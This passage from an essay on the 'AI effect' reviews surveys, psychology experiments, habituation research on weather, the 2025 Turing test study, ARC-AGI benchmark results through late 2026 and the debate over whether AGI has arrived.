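The investment banker William Janeway had anticipated something similar before the slump, at a 1983 meeting on the AI business. He said only some pieces of AI deserved funding, perhaps "the ones that by definition no longer are Artificial Intelligence". This is quite a sensible rule for an investor, since research problems are risky and solved ones can become products.

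Not everyone avoided the word, and some avoided it for other reasons. Patrick Winston announced in *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence* that "AI is back" after a business briefing at MIT in September 1997, where Microsoft, Disney and others had described products that used AI. He supervised Phillips's thesis and had co-founded a company that still advertised its use of AI in 1999. Neural network researchers still avoided AI in 2011, when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to help choose its papers and few accepted. By then they had a large conference of their own and remembered that the AI field had once excluded them.

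### Do people recognise AI when they use it?

Surveys of ordinary users, who have no investors to reassure, might come closer to measuring perception. In *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, Maese describes a late-2024 web survey of nearly 4,000 US adults, which Gallup (2025) released with its partner Telescope in January 2025. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Asked whether they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 36% of respondents said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. Yet 99% had used at least one of six products that Gallup counts as AI-enabled: voice assistants, navigation, weather forecasts, social media, streaming and online shopping. Gallup combined those who said no with those who were unsure and concluded that nearly two-thirds of Americans use AI without realising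 it.

This conclusion depends heavily on the list. Weather forecasts were the most widely used item, at 87%, and someone who believes that they come mainly from simulations of the atmosphere could answer "no" without being confused about anything. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are a fairer test, because they take spoken requests and answer them. Among people who said they had used no AI, 35% had used one that week, as had 47% of those who were unsure. As a share of all adults, that is

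0.50 × 0.35 + 0.14 × 0.47 ≈ 0.24

So about 24% of adults had used a voice assistant without reporting that they had used AI. This covers only one product, but it is well below 64%. It may also matter that Telescope has some interest in the finding that AI is already everywhere, since Jones (2025), in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*, describes it as an AI investor.

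Small changes in wording seem to change survey answers a lot. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* cites two other surveys alongside Gallup's. YouGov found in 2025 that 28% of adults use "AI tools" at least weekly, while in a Pew survey 57% said they interact with AI at least several times a week. Only 33% of Pew's respondents had ever used a chatbot, so at least 24% of adults must have been thinking of something other than chatbots. Many people therefore still apply the word "AI" to more ordinary software.

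Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* tested recognition more directly by asking Americans to identify six everyday uses of AI. Many knew of common uses, but fewer could identify all six. As in Gallup's survey, the researchers decided in advance what counts as AI, which is the point in dispute. Neither result can show that people stopped calling streaming or spam filters AI, because they may never have thought of them as AI. A pollster would have to ask the same question about the same product over many years to show that.

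### The label comes back

In the mid-1990s, firms that had AI were using other names for it. Since about 2022, companies have described more and more products as AI, including some that don't use it. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said that it fed its clients' data into AI that predicted which companies would do well, but the Commission found that it had no such capability. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

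The remark credited to McCarthy, then, no longer holds as a general rule. Neural networks lost the name "AI" when they worked badly and regained it after they worked well, which is the opposite of the rule. A single well-understood algorithm inside a larger product may still tend to lose the name, as A* did with the public, but Gallup counts the navigation app that contains A* as AI.

People may use the name "AI" when it helps them and drop it when it hurts, which would help explain much of the pattern. Founders avoided the name when it frightened investors, and companies took it up again when it attracted investment. If this is right, companies should label fewer products "AI" in another investment slump, even if the software keeps improving. But this doesn't explain why the algebraists organised their own conference in 1966, when MIT's AI laboratory still had plenty of ARPA money.

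## Experiments on how people react to advances and to steady change

Historical cases show that people changed what they said about chess or calculus, but rarely show why. Experiments can get closer to the reasons. Researchers can tell one group about progress in AI and another about something else, then compare their answers. They can also show everyone the same picture and vary only whether people believe a machine made it.

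Psychologists have run experiments on how people react to advances and to steady change, and some of their results fit the usual explanation of the AI effect. The evidence on habituation is less direct, because it comes from research on how people notice climate change.

### What people call essential to being human

The best-known experiments share the name "AI effect", though they measured something else. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford University, got the idea when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and turned to what AI couldn't yet do. Monin also kept hearing that each advance was "just mimicry and pattern matching", although people learn by imitation too.

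These remarks are examples of discounting. Santoro and Monin explained them using social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others. When people compared themselves with animals, they pointed to language and reason as what set them apart. If they now compare themselves with AI, and AI is good at both, they may start to emphasise other traits.

Santoro and Monin tested this in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. They began with a list of 20 human attributes, half of which they thought people share with AI:

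| Shared with AI | Distinctive of humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
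| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

The researchers had divided 20 attributes into those distinctive to humans and those shared with AI, and they checked this division by asking 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, but only slightly more capable on the shared ones. In the main experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the other group did.

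Later studies in the series tested other explanations, such as participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The result held up, and in the last study, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it. Monin called the rise a "bump". With about 400 people in each group, an experiment will usually detect a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so a result like this can be reliable even if it is small.

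The researchers had also expected people to rate the shared attributes as less essential, but this didn't happen. Those who had read about AI considered logic and language as essential as the other participants did. In the usual story about moving goalposts, people come to value the machine's abilities less and the abilities it lacks more. Santoro and Monin found only the second change. Their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology compares AI to the hand-held calculator, which they say made mental algebra irrelevant to showing true intelligence. Their results don't support the comparison very well, since computation was one of the shared attributes, whose ratings did not fall.

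The main experiment also didn't ask anyone to judge a machine. A person can decide that love matters more than ever to being human and still think that AlphaGo is brilliant. Tesler thought that people's idea of what makes them human leads them to deny that machines are intelligent. Santoro and Monin have evidence for something like the first part of his claim, but they didn't test whether people deny that machines are intelligent.

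It is also unclear whether the participants were biased. An article about AI contains no evidence on how much love matters to being human, so if the question is read strictly, they had no reason to change their ratings. But "essential to being human" can also mean "what sets humans apart", which depends on what humans are compared with. Almost everything on the list sets people apart from trees, but only about half of it sets them apart from AI, so the two groups may have been answering slightly different questions.

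### Later studies with chatbots

Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. Researchers have since run related experiments with chatbots, but the ones below also changed the questions, so none is a direct replication.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did find the downgrading that Santoro and Monin had expected. It studied agency, the capacity to think and act, including planning and communication. In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. All then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 among those who read about capable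 robots, 5.01 among those who read nothing and 5.20 among those who read about primitive robots. The gap between the first two is just under half a standard deviation, and there was also a drop in a second experiment with 350 people.

The scale is a problem because it has robots at one end and humans at the other. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT is good at planning may decide that planning is essential for robots, and move their answer towards the robot end without thinking it matters any less in people. Santoro and Monin asked about humans alone and found no drop. The simplest explanation for both results is that people now see agency as something they share with machines, but don't value it less.

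A smaller study by Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone (2024) found that people judge themselves and humanity differently. *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, by the developmental psychologist who writes as pilyoung, describes how 133 people answered questions about the mind before and after reading examples of ChatGPT answering difficult questions. Afterwards they rated their own capacity to act and feel higher, but rated the human mind as less unique. Answering the same questions twice could explain some of the change. Still, by rating the human mind as less unique, participants conceded that machines had caught up a little, which people defending human uniqueness at all costs would be unlikely to do.

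Humanlike AI can even lower people's view of other people. *AI-induced dehumanization (2024)* reports five studies of virtual assistants and robots with social and emotional skills. Participants credited these machines with something like a human mind, then judged people, such as employees, to be less human, and in some cases treated them worse. When the researchers gave the machine abilities that no human has, participants stressed the contrast between people and machines instead, and the effect reversed. The reaction that Santoro and Monin found may therefore depend on AI seeming clever but cold, and could weaken as more people use chatbots that seem to have feelings.

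### Rating the same work under two labels

Experiments in which people judge the machine's work itself provide better evidence of discounting. In *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) showed people the same artwork with different labels. People liked it less when the label named AI as the maker, because they found it less creative and felt less awe. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

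The picture was the same in both cases, so nobody can have rated it lower for a fault they saw in it. A bias against machines should produce this kind of result. However, "creative" can describe how something was made as well as how it looks, and the label gives information about how it was made. The same chess move, for example, can come from insight or from checking millions of positions. Anyone who believes that only humans can create must, to be consistent, call the AI's picture less creative. Whether this is prejudice depends on whether they have a reason for that belief, which we can't learn from the experiment. Liking the picture less is harder to defend.

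Advice is a useful comparison because people want it to work. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants said they would rather not get personal advice from an AI. Yet participants in another study rated AI-generated advice as better, more effective and even more authentic than advice from people. This advantage shrank when they knew that ChatGPT had written it, and the order in which they read the advice also mattered. So people do mark down a machine's work, even work they would otherwise prefer.

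Readers' tendency to discount creative writing when told that AI was involved seems hard to change. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran sixteen online experiments, adjusting each based on the last, to find out when this disclosure affects readers more or less. Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, describes the result in its listing of the paper as a persistent bias related to authenticity.

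These results are evidence that people consistently discount machine-made work. The AI effect is supposed to be a change that happens when a machine succeeds, so showing it would take a different experiment. Researchers could ask people what a machine would have to write to count as creative, then show them a machine's story that meets their description and ask the question again.

### Does understanding remove the magic?

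Rodney Brooks complained that people call a piece of intelligence mere computation once researchers understand it. If he is right, people who know more about AI should be less impressed by it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested a similar prediction in seven studies, reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They measured people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice tests rather than asking them to rate their own knowledge. One test had 25 questions, and the other had 17, which the researchers picked from questions that Claude and ChatGPT had written.

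In one study, a representative sample of 1,006 Americans took the longer test and rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" from 1 to 7. Ratings were 0.09 points lower for each extra correct answer, so someone with 18 correct answers would be expected to rate AI about 0.9 points less magical than someone with 8.

Another study, with 1,000 participants and the shorter test, also asked whether AI could do seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane. The last column below compares someone one standard deviation above the average score with someone one standard deviation below it, a gap of about 4.6 correct answers:

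| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Change per extra correct answer | More knowledgeable minus less knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems magical | −0.13 | −0.6 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.14 | −0.6 |
| AI can do the tasks | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.04 | −0.2 |

Brooks seems to have been right that people who understand AI find it less magical. But these people also thought it could do more, which fits poorly with the idea that understanding AI leads people to belittle it. They were also less afraid of it, but less keen to use it. In four surveys by Tully and colleagues, however, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more, while only 10% to 19% predicted that they would want to use it less. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers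 they would target with AI products, all of them chose the more knowledgeable ones.

Tully and colleagues' explanation resembles what the critics of Deep Blue said about chess. Someone who knows how these systems work can see how an AI might predict which jokes people will laugh at without having a sense of humour, while someone who doesn't know may assume that it has one and be amazed. If this is right, the pattern should depend on the task, and in the last study it did. In that study, 1,006 people said whether they would rather have a human or an AI do each of several tasks. More knowledgeable people were less willing to choose the AI for tasks that called for distinctively human attributes, by 0.12 points per correct answer, but more willing, by 0.08 points, for tasks that called only for attributes that people share with AI, such as logic.

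The studies can't show that learning about AI makes it seem less magical, because nobody taught the participants anything. Another item on the magic scale was "Artificial intelligence seems to conjure answers out of thin air". Anyone who has heard of training data will tend to disagree with it, so the scale partly measures knowledge a second time. The researchers also found that people in countries with more AI talent were less keen on AI, but they measured talent by such things as job titles and coding activity, which are weak evidence of what ordinary citizens know. Being able to fly a plane also isn't the same as being intelligent, so a well-informed person could give AI the highest rating for capability and still agree with Searle.

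### How long unusual weather stays unusual

People can also stop being impressed by something just by getting used to it, without learning anything. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a version of this, which he called "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured decline from there. The standard therefore fell as the stocks shrank, and few people saw how much had been lost in total.

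Pauly's baseline moved when one generation replaced another, but Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found that the baseline for weather moves within a few years. They analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those that contained words about the weather. For each county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with the average for that week in 1981–1990. Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others since then, they could compare reactions to the same departure from that average where it was new and where people had experienced it for years.

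During cold parts of the year, a week 3°C colder than the old average at first led to extra posts about the weather. In counties that had been this cold for more than five years in a row, it no longer did. Unusual heat in humid places stopped being remarkable even faster, though that estimate is less precise. The researchers concluded that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, and that years two to four count most. In symbols, the baseline in year y is

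B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

where T is the temperature in a given year and the weights w add up to 1.

A little algebra shows why this could hide a steady trend. Suppose the temperature rises by r degrees every year. The weather k years ago was then rk degrees cooler, so the gap between today's weather and the baseline is

r × (2w₂ + 3w₃ + … + 8w₈)

The bracket is the average age of the weather in people's memories. With equal weights it would be five years, but it is probably less because the more recent years count most. If the climate warms by 0.05°C a year, the gap is at most about 0.25°C, which is hard to notice among the ordinary differences between one year and the next. After fifty years the temperature has risen by 2.5°C, but the gap is no larger. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of a high-emissions future and found that, on average,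 26% of years in this century would still seem cooler than expected.

People may stop mentioning unusual weather because it no longer bothers them. To check, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts gloomier, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had changed what they expected, but the researchers found no sign of adaptation.

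The study covers only average temperatures, and the researchers acknowledge that people may not get used to storms and wildfires in the same way. Fewer posts about the weather could also partly reflect less news coverage. People can stop posting about the heat while remaining alarmed about the climate, although the researchers did find that local belief in climate change was linked to how warm it was relative to the shifting baseline.

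### Whether the lake froze

How large a trend seems to people also depends on what they are shown. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, while the other saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers had matched the graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both. On a scale from 1 to 10, the temperature group rated the effect of climate change on the town 6.6 on average and the lake group rated it 7.5, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in a sample of 766. The lake group also thought that the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures.

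A version with real lakes gave a similar result, 7.8 against 6.7. This comparison was slightly less fair because the researchers had picked the five lakes whose freezing records showed the strongest trends, which may have favoured the freezing graphs.

Part of the explanation seems to be that yes-or-no data make a gradual change look sudden. In another experiment, with nearly 400 people, 73% of those who saw a lake graph thought it contained an abrupt shift, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph, though neither kind of graph had one. People who thought they saw a shift also judged the effect of climate change to be larger, whichever graph they had seen.

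Seeing a sudden change in the lake data isn't necessarily careless. Suppose that over ten winters a lake freezes four times, fails to freeze once, freezes again, and then fails to freeze four times. If the chance of freezing fell steadily from 95% to 5%, the probability of this exact sequence would be about 3%. If the lake was instead certain to freeze for four winters and then had a one-in-six chance each winter, the probability would be about 7%. The sudden explanation fits better, partly because its numbers suit these ten winters, even though a gradual decline can easily produce such a record. Liu and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate the most likely moment of change, and it also identified particular years more confidently with lake data than with temperatures. With temperatures, the model could attribute much of a slow drift to ordinary variation.

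Emotion may explain some of the effect, since losing a skating season is sadder than a rise in average temperature. When the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F", the new labels made a difference only when the trend was hard to see. But all the participants looked at eighty years of data in a single sitting, so we can't tell from this whether people would stay impressed by a lake that had failed to freeze every winter for ten years.

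### From weather to AI

None of these studies measures habituation to AI progress, and none sampled officials. Anyone who relies on this evidence to assume habituation in an argument about AI policy is reasoning by analogy from how people get used to weather. The analogy leads to several predictions, some of them unexpected.

If people got used to AI as quickly as Moore and colleagues' Twitter users got used to cold weeks, any particular ability would seem ordinary in about five years. That sounds plausible for a phone that takes dictation. But under the same formula, people would still notice new progress. When something improves by the same amount every year, the gap between the present and the baseline stays constant, so each year should be about as surprising as the last. If progress speeds up, the surprise should grow. People would, however, lose their sense of how much AI has improved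 in total.

A constant gap can also be large. Warming is easy to miss because a few years of it amount to less than the difference between a mild winter and a hard one. AI has changed much faster than that. At the end of 2026, the part of the baseline two to four years back covers late 2022 to late 2024, roughly the first two years of ChatGPT. Someone who compares today's systems with the systems of that period should see a large difference. The image of a frog that fails to notice the water warming, popular in discussions of climate change, may therefore be a poor guide to AI.

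The comparison with weather is imperfect because everyone feels the weather, whereas people have to use a new AI system, or at least read about it, to find out what it can do. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 and never went back may believe that little has changed because they haven't seen any progress, rather than because they have become used to it. To an observer, this would look a lot like habituation, but the remedy would be different.

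Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people will notice AI progress mainly when it changes the answer to a yes-or-no question. A rising test score is like a temperature record, while "Has a computer beaten the world champion?" is like asking whether the lake froze. Chess programs improved for decades before 1997, but the answer changed from no to yes only with that year's match. It has stayed yes since, however much stronger the programs have become. Perhaps this is one reason why people who follow AI keep looking for new things that machines can't do, since each provides a new question whose answer can still change.

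In their summary for SPSP, Santoro and Monin ask whether people will become "inured to AI advances". Another team could easily test this directly by repeating their experiment. Santoro and Monin collected their data before most people had used a chatbot, so the team could give the same two articles and the same 20 attributes to a similar group today. If people have become used to AI, reading about it should change the ratings less than it did then. The researchers would also have to ask how much participants already knew about AI, since the change could also be smaller because the article told them nothing new.

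## The Turing test and the ARC puzzles: tests that machines came to pass

It is easier to tell whether people have changed their standard for machine intelligence if someone wrote it down beforehand. Alan Turing did so in 1950, and language models met his standard in 2025. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published a very different test in 2019, and its organisers have since released two harder versions.

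### What Turing proposed

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to decide which is the person. Both witnesses try to seem human, and the machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. Questions can cover almost any subject, so engineers can't prepare the machine for just one, as IBM's engineers did for chess. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) summarises Turing's reasoning that if people can't tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

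Turing also predicted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that by the end of the century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. He thought people would by then speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He therefore expected the opposite of the AI effect, since the meaning of "thinking" would widen to include machines as they improved.

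Turing also saw that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, then pauses for about thirty seconds before giving the wrong answer to an addition problem.

### The 2025 experiment

Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the game with 126 psychology students, then with 158 people recruited through Prolific. Interrogators messaged both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained for analysis.

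All the language models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games the researchers also gave them a persona: a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't try very hard to convince anyone. The table shows how often interrogators took each system for the human:

| System | All games | Students | Prolific |
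|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

If a machine and a person were equally convincing, interrogators would choose each as the human half the time. In both groups, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more human than the actual people. The test also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, to check whether interrogators were merely guessing. If they had been, they would have chosen ELIZA half the time too, but they did not.

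Turing's forecast set a lower threshold of 30%, since an interrogator who is right 70% of the time mistakes the machine for the human the other 30%. GPT-4.5 and Llama met this threshold overall even without the persona, though not among the students. But ELIZA came within three percentage points of it among the Prolific participants, which suggests that 30% was too easy.

### What researchers made of the result

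There are two reasons in the table to doubt that the game measures intelligence. The persona doubled how often interrogators judged GPT-4.5 human without making the model any more capable, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it was far more capable. Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

Jones and Bergen accept much of this. They call the game a test of humanlikeness and, more narrowly, of the ability to deceive. But they dispute the charge that the models won by simple tricks, because a model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This argument is only partly convincing. Interrogators cited linguistic style more often than any other reason for their choices, and someone who judges by style may well prefer a good imitation to a real person.

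Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may now see social intelligence as the hardest thing for a machine to imitate, which fits what Santoro and Monin found. The standard for passing the Turing test therefore changes over time, since interrogators are free to ask about whatever they think machines still can't do.

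Many objections to the test are much older than the result. Jones and Bergen trace the complaint that judges are too easily fooled to Gunderson in 1964 and to Hayes and Ford in 1995. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, called the test a "red herring" because it leaves the definition of intelligence to unreliable human judges. He thought Turing had meant it mainly as a device in a philosophical argument. These critics did not change their standard when a machine passed, because they had never accepted the test as a measure of intelligence.

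Others made the complaint afterwards. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy and reportedly "passed" by exploiting gullible judges. The comparison is a little unfair to Jones and Bergen, whose interrogators had a real person to compare with the machine. In this version of the game, interrogators had spotted older language models more than 90% of the time. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) grants that language models have passed the Turing test by many measures, then asks whether this makes them intelligent.

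These critics do rather well on the questions raised by chess. They had not endorsed the old standard, and Chollet had said what he wanted instead. Evidence that the machines failed at other tasks also came quickly. o3, a reasoning model from the same company as GPT-4.5, solved at most 3% of a set of puzzles that people find easy, in the same spring that GPT-4.5 was passing for human.

### Measuring how well a machine learns

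Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks AI researchers have confused intelligence with skill. A program can have a skill, such as playing chess, without the general abilities a person would need to learn it. Chollet attributes the intelligence behind a chess program to the people who wrote it. He concludes that being good at a particular task never proves intelligence, except when the task is itself to learn new skills of many different kinds.

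He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Much simplified, the credit a system gets for reaching a given level of skill at a task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

averaged over many tasks. Priors are what the system knew at the start, experience is the practice it has had, and generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond both. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but the one that needed ten rounds is far more intelligent by this measure. A developer with unlimited training data can buy skill without buying intelligence.

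Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to put this into practice. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on basic ideas as close as possible to those people are born with, and each has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help much.

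ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-2, announced in March 2025, keeps the format of the original, ARC-AGI-1, but is harder. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes both as measuring passive fluid intelligence, meaning that the solver reasons about a problem it is given. ARC-AGI-3, announced in March 2026, puts the solver in a small interactive world without stating the rules or even the goal, so the solver has to explore.

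ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published most of the scores below. The o3 score on ARC-AGI-2 is from a May 2025 paper by Chollet and colleagues. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the foundation's November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the latest competition results.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
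| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | 41–53%, depending on reasoning effort |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Frontier models | Under 1% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
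| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

As late as May 2026, two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about four months.

The standard and adapted scores come from setups that differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted setup also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for these features in July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. They matter more than extra thinking time, since GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with extra reasoning switched off,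 according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies because it treats every model alike. Nobody should compare a score from one setup with a score from the other. TNW admits that it did this when it set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the adapted setup, beside an older model's 7.8%, from the standard one.

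### When is it fair to replace a test?

A test of how well a system handles novelty stops measuring that ability once researchers have studied the puzzles and trained models on similar ones, because the puzzles are no longer novel. The organisers then need new puzzles to go on measuring it. Teachers write new exam questions every year for much the same reason, and replacing the puzzles need not mean refusing to admit that machines have made progress.

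ARC Prize's record is good in other ways. People could solve all of ARC-AGI-3's environments when it came out. ARC Prize also doesn't seem to have introduced the test to escape high scores on ARC-AGI-2, since it was already publishing lessons from a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025, months before it announced that the best competition entry had reached only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. When the scores jumped, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize acknowledged it, calling the model a "meaningful step change" in a quote on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

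ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. However, Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will be here once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is demanding, but a machine could meet it. It may be harder to apply to the next version, ARC-AGI-4, which Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes as a test of open-ended innovation. If most people do badly on that test, a machine's failure will no longer show that it lacks something ordinary people have.

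A critic can also refuse to concede by deciding in advance to count only failures as evidence. The post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls o3's low score clear evidence that the best models fall far short of human-level general intelligence, but says that a human-level score would not be evidence of such intelligence. Taken literally, the two claims can't both be right, because if failing a test makes general intelligence less likely, passing it must make it more likely.

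The two results can differ in strength, however. Suppose a generally intelligent system would pass with probability 0.99 and any other system with probability 0.5. Then

- failing multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 1/50
- passing multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2

So the poster could reasonably say that success would be weak evidence, but not that it would be none.

How weak the evidence from a pass is depends on whether narrow methods can also pass, and the results for ARC are mixed. Case and Danger's program, which uses no neural network and needs about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle, solved 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, more than four times o3's score. Faisal reports that in the 2026 competition four teams scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and one reached 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Their programs were built for the contest, and presumably few people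 would call them generally intelligent. Their success raises the 0.5 in the example and makes a pass less informative, much as Deep Blue's did for chess.

GPT-6 Astra is better evidence because OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose model. It also learned efficiently, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. But Chollet's formula counts everything a system has learned before the test, and a language model is trained on far more text than any person has read.

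### Has AGI arrived?

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test.) They used a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they set out three levels of evidence: the conversation and basic literacy of the Turing test, expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They argued that models had reached the first two levels and that hardly any human reaches the third. Belkin said people resist this conclusion partly because it threatens their belief that humans are unique, which is how Larry Tesler had earlier explained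 the AI effect.

Much of the commentary depends on judging machines by their behaviour, as we judge each other. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces this to functionalism, roughly the view that something is a mind because of what it does. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, would behave just as well without being intelligent.

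The table would be too big to build. Jones and Bergen capped messages at 300 characters. Even with only 26 letters and a space, that allows 27^300, or about 10^429, different opening messages, while the visible universe has around 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible and says his point is conceptual. His example does show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but a method nobody could use is no reason to think that an actual machine passed without intelligence. Maudlin adds that language models are an unintelligent system of manageable size, but that assumes the conclusion he is arguing for.

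He is more persuasive when he says that where an answer comes from is also evidence. We can identify fruit in a shop at a glance, but we should look more closely if we know that people have been making convincing fakes. So asking more of a computer than of a person isn't automatically biased.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, goes further. He argues that we know how language models work, and that statistical prediction of the next piece of text is enough to explain what they do. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. This condition is close to the 1982 joke that if you can understand how it works, it isn't AI. It is also the clearest case in the dispute of a standard that no machine seems able to meet, since a working computer's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour.

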